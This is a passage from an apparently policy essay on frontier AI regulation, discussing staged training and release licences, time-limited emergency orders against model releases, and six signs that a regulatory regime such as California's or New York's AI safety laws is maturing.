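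A staged licence lets a developer find out about an objection before it spends $1 billion on training, but it also gives the developer an early official approval to rely on afterwards. The regulator can limit that reliance by stating that permission to train does not guarantee permission to release, and by listing the test results that would lead it to refuse release.

ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers now know that the government may block a release, but have little idea what would cause it to. ARI proposes replacing this with emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court could uphold an order only if there were substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Developers would still risk losing a launch,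 but they could reasonably anticipate the grounds and the procedure.

### Signs that a regime has left its infancy

Hattingh does not explain how to tell when a regulatory regime is no longer in its infancy. Age alone is a poor guide, since legislatures can ignore an industry for decades. The following signs would be easier for a court to check:

- **Rejected rules.** Legislators have considered a specific requirement and dropped it, so developers can infer something from its absence. This has happened with audits in California and with the state's access to unredacted safety documents in New York.
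- **Shared wording.** Several jurisdictions use the same definitions and exemptions. California, New York and Illinois now do so for frontier safety laws.
- **Amendments.** Legislatures spend more time revising AI laws than writing first ones. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect.
- **Enforcement.** Officials have penalised inadequate disclosures or published guidance on what is adequate. New York and Illinois cannot have done this yet, because their laws start in January 2027.
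- **Court rulings.** Judges have decided how much detail a law requires, or what a developer could expect. *xAI v. Bonta* could provide the first such ruling for training data.
- **Specific prices.** Investors adjust what they pay for a particular rule, for instance when the buyer of an AI company makes the seller cover losses from a named disclosure law. General warnings about regulation are not enough.

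By these signs, some parts of AI law are maturing faster than others. Rules on safety documents already show the first three signs, while US training-data rules still depend heavily on one undefined phrase in AB 2013. A developer that invents a safety test in 2027 will therefore have a somewhat better claim to keep it secret than xAI had for its datasets in 2023.
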